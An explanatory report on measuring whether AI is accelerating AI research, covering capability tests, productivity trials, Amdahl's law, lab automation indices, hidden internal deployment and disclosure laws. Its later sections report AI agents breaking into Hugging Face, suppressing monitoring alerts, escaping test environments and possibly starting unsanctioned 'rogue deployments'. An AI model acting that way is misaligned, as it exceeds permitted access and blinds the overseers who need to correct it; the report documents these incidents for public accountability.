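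Capability tests can reveal a break in AI research without representing all work, because much of that research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results. The AI Futures Project therefore considered METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Witkin himself reports. If AI research can advance mostly through checkable work, as chess programs did, a test of checkable work is well suited to tracking it, even if it is useless for predicting how soon AI will run a hospital. In that case, METR's result on designing evaluations is particularly important, because research also involves deciding what to measure.

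METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though the horizons differed greatly between fields. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list. It found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence that AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks. However, it covered only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the ratings do not measure how well AI handles the rest of a job.

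### Programmers at work

A randomised trial can show whether AI speeds up people in their normal jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Estimates of time saved in worker surveys rely on the same kind of judgment, so they could be badly wrong.

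The trial used early-2025 tools, and METR repeated it with newer ones. In the second trial, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result clearly ruled out no effect. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the new data as part of an effort to improve how METR assesses AI's effect on research. That trial probably understated the benefit, because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back tasks for which they wanted to use it. Randomised trials of a tool get harder to run as it becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

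Studies that count output in the field show larger gains. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose to 2.09 times their baseline. But programmers can split the same work into smaller proposals, and reviewers may reject some of them, so this does not mean that the programmers finished twice as much software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A bottleneck could explain the first two figures. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases.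 Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56% unless the design, testing and review that make up the rest also became faster. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads suggests a further limit, since people have only so much use for new software.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeeded without help on real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

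These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, fitting METR's type of curve to the figures gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than on METR's tests. But 2.4 hours is only about one-seventeenth of a 40-hour working week.

Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimates horizons of about nine minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from tests are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and concludes that the gap is widening.

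Naam is right that a test horizon is not the length of job a company can hand over to AI. But his multiples exaggerate the shortfall in ability, because METR's times are for people new to a project. He reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than they are. If so, the unexplained gap at OpenAI shrinks to about threefold at 80% success and less than twofold at 50%.

The 80% figures are also sensitive to how many requests were impossible to fulfil. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tries to correct for this, but a small error in the correction could change the result a lot. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved. If they kept delegating harder ones, the success rates understate progress.

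### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether a customer would accept the work. Its 240 projects come from the freelance market and cover 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or at least 25 hours each on average. People compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The main measure is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

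The best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects when the test began. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The top score rose more than sixfold in eight months, but the best model still failed on about five projects in six. The latest score alone doesn't show how fast AI was improving, and the growth rate alone is also misleading, because extrapolating it would have AI completing every project within another eight months.

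Even this test leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside two similar tests. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A model could therefore score highly without being able to replace a professional, who also has to find clients, learn what they want and revise the work when they change their minds.

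### What a closing or persistent gap would mean

If performance in real work lags behind test results by a constant factor, it follows the same curve after a delay. At one doubling every four months, a 17-fold gap equals about four doublings, or 16 months, and even a 100-fold gap would be less than 27 months. Evidence that tests overstate today's abilities is therefore, by itself, a reason to expect a delay of a year or two, which is short compared with the decades that gradual diffusion would take.

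A widening gap between test results and real work would be a stronger objection. If horizons measured in tests double every 3.6 months and horizons in real work double every five months, the ratio between them nearly doubles each year. Performance in real work would still be improving exponentially, so the widening gap alone would not rule out a break, but forecasts based on tests would become steadily less reliable.

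The amount of finished work could catch up with test scores in two ways. Companies might gradually reorganise design, review and testing around AI, as factories did around electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that. Or AI might take over those steps. To tell which is happening, researchers could follow teams that switch to a new model and change nothing else. If their releases of working, widely used software doubled within a few months, AI's abilities must have been the main constraint. The same result across many companies would be hard to reconcile with slow adaptation.

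A persistent gap is harder to interpret, because it could come from weak judgment in the models or from slow organisations and limited demand. It would also be weak evidence about research inside an AI company, where a product can be useful before it has customers. A gap in programming would be more informative, because *AI 2027* expects AI to excel there first and programmers adopted AI early. If test horizons reached months while programmers still released only 30% more software and OpenAI's agents still failed at half of its short research tasks, the scenario's path from superhuman coding to automated research would look much less likely.

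## Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology pay special attention to the pace of AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to depart from the normal course there first, before economic growth or employment changes. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that recursive self-improvement would count against their thesis that AI is a normal technology.

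Members of both camps discussed how to detect a research speedup at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor took part, and Larsen of *AI 2027* helped write the workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The report lists measurements of research progress as one of three especially valuable indicators that are feasible to collect now, but warns that new data may not settle the dispute.

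### Four patterns of automation

The CSET report describes four ways in which the automation of AI research might go.

| Pattern | What AI takes over | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the research, until no bottleneck is left | AI's boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and a thousandfold |
| Fizzle | A growing share of the research | The extra research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early |
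| Amdahl's law | Some activities, such as coding, but not others, such as devising research programmes | The remaining human work limits the overall pace |
| Expanding human tasks | Existing tasks, while progress keeps requiring new ones that AI cannot yet do | Progress may be very rapid, but people stay central to it |

All four look similar at the start, because in each one AI does more and more of today's research tasks. One example that fits every row of the table comes from an employee of an AI company, who told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

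Later the patterns diverge. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that supports the expanding pattern, since under an explosion people would run out of such work. An explosion and a fizzle are harder to tell apart, because AI's share of research rises in both and they differ only in how much the additional research achieves.

### How one slow step limits the whole

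Amdahl's law comes from computer science. It gives the overall speedup when only part of a process becomes faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is that part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose half of all research work runs 50 times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 50 = 0.51 of the original time and runs about twice as fast.

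| Share of the work that runs 50 times faster | Overall speedup | Limit if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |
| 100% | 50 | None |

Automating the first half of AI research only doubles its pace, whereas going from 90% to 99% quadruples it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the share of work that AI does, so anyone tracking that share could miss the speed-up.

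The table also shows that research can accelerate greatly before AI does all of it. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking this possibility.

Human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, in which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall speed. Anthropic could find more human reviewers, but only letting AI do more of the reviewing would remove the human bottleneck.

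### Whether the gains compound

Amdahl's law describes the speedup at one moment. Whether research then keeps getting faster depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research and software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But ideas may get harder to find as research accumulates. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles.

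If the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r) / r) times as long as the one before. The table is based on an assumed six months for the first doubling.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 12 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
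| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3 years |

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above one, so progress keeps accelerating until chips, data or some physical limit slows it. If r is below one, the doublings take longer and longer and progress slows down, even though people are no longer involved in the process.

Research uplift measures how much faster research goes at a given time with AI than without it, so it does not reveal r, which describes how returns change as research accumulates. Two companies might each find that AI doubles their pace today, but if r is 1.2 at one and 0.8 at the other, their rates of progress would diverge widely after full automation.

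Estimating r requires data on both research effort and results. If total effort doubled three times while the computing power needed for a fixed result halved four times, r would be 4/3. But a company that hired more researchers probably also bought more chips for their experiments, and the chips may account for some of the improvement. Effort is also hard to measure once AI contributes to it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026, but that number does not show how many human researchers it would take to do the same work.

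Researchers disagree about the strength of the feedback. Chan and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, who explore how software progress alone could keep accelerating, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably would not speed up AI progress. They also cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that computing power and mental work complement each other in frontier experiments. If so, a company with unlimited AI researchers would still be limited by its chips, and the fixed-chip calculation above would overestimate what extra AI researchers could achieve.

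### What CSET and GovAI would measure

Toner et al. and Chan et al. propose overlapping lists of indicators. The table shows the ones most directly related to the pace of research and leaves out several about whether people can still supervise it. Timing is relative to the automation of research.

| Indicator | What would suggest automation | Timing | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research tasks | AI replicates papers or picks the better of two ideas | Leads | Test questions leaked into the training data |
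| Size of delegated tasks | Staff hand over larger projects and intervene less | Lags | Busy staff check less carefully |
| Researchers' time | People spend less time on experiments and more on directing and checking AI | Lags | The company changes its priorities |
| Research spending mix | Computing takes a larger share, salaries a smaller one | Lags | Bigger training runs or more expensive chips |
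| Number of researchers | Fewer people do the same amount of research | Lags | Funding falls |
| Computing power for a fixed result | The amount needed falls faster than before | Lags | Better data or larger scale |

Even the lagging indicators could move well before national productivity figures.

Tests give the earliest warning, but mostly about the easier parts of research. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and setting a research strategy. They knew of no tests for the top two rungs and expect little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next.

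The number of researchers may be especially slow to fall as AI takes over their work. People become more valuable while some of the work still requires them, so a company might hire more researchers just as AI takes over most of it. In a sudden transition, the company might also sideline researchers before dismissing them.

The spending mix is easy to calculate, but computing's share can rise even if AI does no more research than before. Suppose a company pays its researchers $100 million and spends $300 million on computing for research, or 75% of the total. If it doubles the size of its training runs and spends $600 million on computing, the share rises to 86%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend also recording what the computing power is used for. A shift towards running AI agents inside the company would be stronger evidence than a rise in total computing, particularly if the computing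 used for those agents grew faster than the computing used to serve customers.

The closest measure of progress is the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. If a company needs half as much this year as last year to reach the same test score, its efficiency has doubled. But some inventions help more in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger. A company could therefore record a large gain in efficiency just by training bigger models with a method it already had.

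### Code, research tasks and staff polls

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, according to the company's most quoted figure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues report that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, although the two companies may count differently.

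The share of code written by AI is a weak sign of faster research. Suppose engineers still write 100,000 lines a month, and AI adds 400,000 lines of tests, internal tools and experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. AI's share is then 80%, but the extra code may be worth little. Even replacing all human coding would have a limited effect. If coding had taken a quarter of the time, research would speed up by at most a third, by Amdahl's law. AI's share of code also cannot rise much further, whatever happens to the pace of research.

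Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September 2026, along with measures of oversight and of how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

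The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and Claude at least collaborates on more than 90%. None of the work has reached AL5, which would require AI to identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

These shares are consistent with a large or a small speedup, because the index does not show how much time collaboration saves. The following estimates assume that the shares measure the time people would need without AI, that the work Claude leads now takes no time, and that the remaining 10% takes as long as ever. If collaboration makes the other 64% of the work 1.5 times as fast, research as a whole runs about 1.9 times as fast. If collaboration saves no time, research runs about 1.35 times as fast.

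The rise is large, but Anthropic reconstructed it from Slack messages and other internal documents, using its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. The definition covers work done with guidance, so it is compatible with the modest success rates OpenAI published for its agents working alone. It also leaves choosing what to study, the top of CSET's ladder, to people.

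Employees report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

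Even an accurate poll would leave the effect on progress unclear. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an earlier claim of fourfold productivity, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compared estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. The table extends these estimates by assuming that progress rises with a fixed power of researchers' speed.

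| Source of the estimate | Labour speedup that doubles progress | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood reads its model | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads its claim | 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A twelvefold gain for researchers could thus do anything from moderately speeding up AI research to nearly tripling its pace. The effect depends on how much the work relies on computing power and experiments, which researchers cannot hurry by working faster.

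### The twofold threshold

The pace of progress is a better sign than any of these inputs because it reflects only what the research achieves. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that pace, which Chan and colleagues quote as AI that could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had produced a considerable speedup, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's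 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, the most thorough outside check so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

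METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

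If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would otherwise be running at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI's added contribution makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms, which account for half of past progress in the scenario. If AI's whole contribution came through algorithms, algorithmic progress would have risen from 0.5 to 1.3 times the old overall rate, a multiplier of 2.6. The scenario has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so METR's central estimate is roughly on its schedule. METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace would imply a multiplier of about 1.5, and its upper figure of 3 would imply about 4.2, so the real pace might be well behind the scenario or slightly ahead of it.

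Mowshowitz thinks the result is several months ahead of the scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

### Separating automation from other causes

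Progress can speed up without any help from AI. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, advances that people could have made without handing much of their research to AI.

The choice of baseline therefore matters. Most of the 2018–2024 period in Anthropic's threshold came before that acceleration, whereas nearly all of METR's baseline came after it. Measured against the earlier pace, progress in 2025 might have looked almost twice as fast, even though AI did far less of the research then. METR's comparison is stricter, though METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

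The other obvious alternative explanation for an acceleration is computing power. A company that triples its training compute every year should make steady progress, all else equal. For progress to accelerate, its compute would have to start growing faster, for instance fivefold a year. METR was confident that this had not happened with training compute at Anthropic. But companies also use chips to run experiments, and having more chips for this can speed up research whether people or AI agents design the experiments.

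A single large model can also distort the trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above expectations in early 2026, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of compute for it. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* added that one result above trend might be a fluke. METR's later estimate depends less on any single model because it includes several newer ones, some of them unreleased.

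Those unreleased models also help explain why published estimates differ. The document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 at 1.7, and METR at 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because METR had results from more new models, so the three figures should not be read as a rapid rise over a few weeks.

The acceleration is less clear outside Anthropic. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', or its older models may have received scores that were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and account for much of the apparent break.

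The index also measures mostly tasks with checkable answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

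### Where AI still falls short

Studies of individual research tasks show less dramatic results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, as CSET's ladder would predict, the agents completed the engineering but did not produce results that experts would accept.

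Similarly, Naam found that agents improved more slowly on OpenAI's research tasks than on METR's tests. This is evidence against a general jump in what AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence against faster research, because a person who directs several unreliable agents and discards their failures may still get more done. METR's interviews at Anthropic support this account. Employees said that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

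A doubling of the pace therefore fits Amdahl's law and an approaching explosion equally well. If AI has made half of the work almost instantaneous, the law predicts that the pace should roughly double and then level off until AI takes over more of the work. The same doubling would be an early stage of an explosion if r is above one and the remaining human work is about to disappear. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

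Repeating the assessment in late 2027 with the same baseline would be more useful than refining the 2026 estimate. If the pace were still about double, the remaining human work would probably be limiting it. If the pace were four or more times the baseline and growth in computing power had not risen to match, research would have sped up severalfold, which would be very hard to explain if bottlenecks persisted.

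## AI systems used inside companies before the public sees them

AI companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it. This internal deployment (a company's use of its own AI system before or without public release) could hide the early part of a departure from the course of a normal technology. The best systems would first speed up their makers' research, while adoption, revenue and productivity figures still reflected older models. Toner and colleagues think research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company and their impact is "suddenly very large".

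### A six-month gap at two speeds

A hypothetical company uses every model internally for six months before releasing it. The table measures capability in months of progress at the usual pace and sets the internal model at zero on 1 January, so the released model starts at −6. It compares steady progress with progress that triples in pace on 1 January.

| Months after 1 January | Internal model, steady pace | Internal model, tripled pace | Released model, steady pace | Released model, tripled pace |
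|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | −3 | −3 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 18 |

Suppose a company releases each model six months after it starts using it internally, and its pace of progress either stays steady or triples at the start of January. The public sees the same models in both cases until July. By then, the internal model is six months of ordinary progress ahead of the released one if the pace has stayed steady, and 18 months ahead if it has tripled. If time horizons double every four months at the usual pace and the released model has a horizon of 40 hours, the internal model's horizon is about 113 hours in the steady case and about 900 hours in the tripled case. Test scores for released models start to rise faster only after July, and outsiders need some months of data to recognise the new trend. Official productivity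 figures would take even longer to show the change.

The company might also lengthen the gap between using a model internally and releasing it. Suppose its pace of progress triples and, over the same year, it stretches the gap from six months to 12. The model it releases the following January is the one it was using internally a year earlier. Released models have advanced by only six months' worth of ordinary progress that year, which looks like a slowdown, although the company's internal models have advanced by three years' worth.

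A shorter delay before public release can also be misleading, because the public falls further behind each month when models improve faster. If internal models improve at three times the usual pace, a two-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a six-month delay at the usual pace. Outsiders therefore need to know both how long companies hold models back and how fast the internal models are improving.

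### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Toner and colleagues reported after CSET's July 2025 workshop that researchers at AI companies often began using new models before their public release. They list the difference between a company's internal and public models among the indicators that would be especially feasible to collect.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Internal use can therefore create risks before a model is released.

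Anthropic provides the best-dated example of a gap between training a model and releasing it. When METR published its assessment of the company's research on 5 November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training had finished in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen. Model 2 had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months. If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimates, that is equivalent to at least six months of progress at the old rate. The practice goes back to at least 2022, the date of another unreleased Anthropic model that METR identified.

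In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they couldn't test how often the model failed or what else it could do. According to press reports, OpenAI also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Outsiders learned about other internal systems through an attack in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose allegations no court has yet tested, notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. In October, OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress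 monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company may therefore not know everything its internal systems are doing.

### Safety concerns and competitive advantage

A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous or because it gives the company an advantage over rivals. If the reports are right, safety was the reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Toner and colleagues expect competition to matter more as AI takes over research, because a company that relies on its best model to stay ahead has a reason to keep it from rivals for longer. Some delays have more ordinary causes, such as testing or a shortage of chips to serve customers, and we can't tell from the dates of Anthropic's three models which cause applied.

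How a company uses a model internally can suggest why it is withholding the model from the public. A company that fears the model will operate outside its limits should also restrict internal use, while one that fears criminal misuse can reasonably let its own researchers keep using it. Unrestricted internal use therefore doesn't prove a competitive motive, but such a motive looks more likely if the company names no safeguard it is waiting for.

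Public data becomes equally out of date whether a company delays a release for safety or for competitive advantage, but the motive affects what happens next. A safety delay should end once the safeguards work, and it slows the company's research if it covers internal use. A competitive delay may lengthen as research speeds up, so progress can appear to slow from outside while it is accelerating inside the company.

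### How well companies can keep the secret

An AI company would find it hard to keep a major advance secret for long. Employees resign and talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that some researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 spoke publicly about existential threats from AI. Holding a system back could also lose the company money, since rivals may release something as good. Large data centres are visible, and companies with heavy losses need products to sell.

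These pressures limit how long a secret can last, but the example above requires only six months. Reuters notes in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that agents had broken out of their test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found the incidents. A data centre's size does not show how much of its computing goes to research. A company can also sell an older model while using a better one internally, as long as no rival sells a model better than the older one.

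Staff may also be less willing to talk than the argument assumes. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders will probably learn within months that a company has a stronger internal model, but they may not learn how much it speeds up research.

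A different objection is that a system used only inside a company may not be powerful outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI needs feedback from real use, which an internal model mostly lacks. Toner and colleagues identify two abilities that would determine how quickly such a system could affect other fields: learning a new task from little data, which they call sample efficiency, and avoiding long sequences of real experiments, for instance by training in simulation. A system with both might move quickly from AI research to medicine or manufacturing. If the system lacked them, a company could automate its own research and still need years of data from hospitals or factories.

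That delay would give governments time to respond, but only if they knew about the acceleration. In Asterisk, both camps agree that rapid secret gains in capability would be dangerous, though they disagree about whether such gains are likely. They want information about capability trends, safety tests and incidents to reach the public quickly.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to the largest developers of advanced models. The EU's rules cover general-purpose models more broadly and add duties for the most capable ones. The table lists the main disclosures.

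| Law | Disclosure | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of its release | The public |
| SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
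| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | The public |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | The public |
| EU AI Act | For the most capable models, notice of passing a computing threshold, and serious incidents | The European Commission |

To detect a hidden break, outsiders would need to know when each model entered internal use, how it scored on the tests used for public models, and roughly how fast research is progressing. None of the disclosures in the table clearly requires this information. SB 53 comes closest because it covers internal use, but its summaries go to a state office and concern catastrophic risk. A company could accurately report that its internal model posed little risk without mentioning that the company's research had tripled in speed. Incident reports would also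 miss that speedup if the model did not misbehave.

The EU's computing notice can show that a very large model exists, but not how much work its developer uses it for internally. Toner and colleagues add that the AI Act may not cover internal deployment outside the EU. They found that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models did little to make research automation visible, and that information about it still came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases.

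Mandatory disclosure has drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already shared information informally, and that a strict duty might give lawyers more say over what companies share. Fixed requirements could also become outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, because most existing laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a sudden acceleration in research is legal. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an employee who knew only that research had sped up might not qualify.

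### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see evidence that companies will not publish. In METR's pilot in early 2026, the four participating companies shared non-public information about their pace of progress as well as their models. But any of them could withdraw silently before approving what METR disclosed. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

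In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

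Anthropic's first choice does not fit the second condition well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

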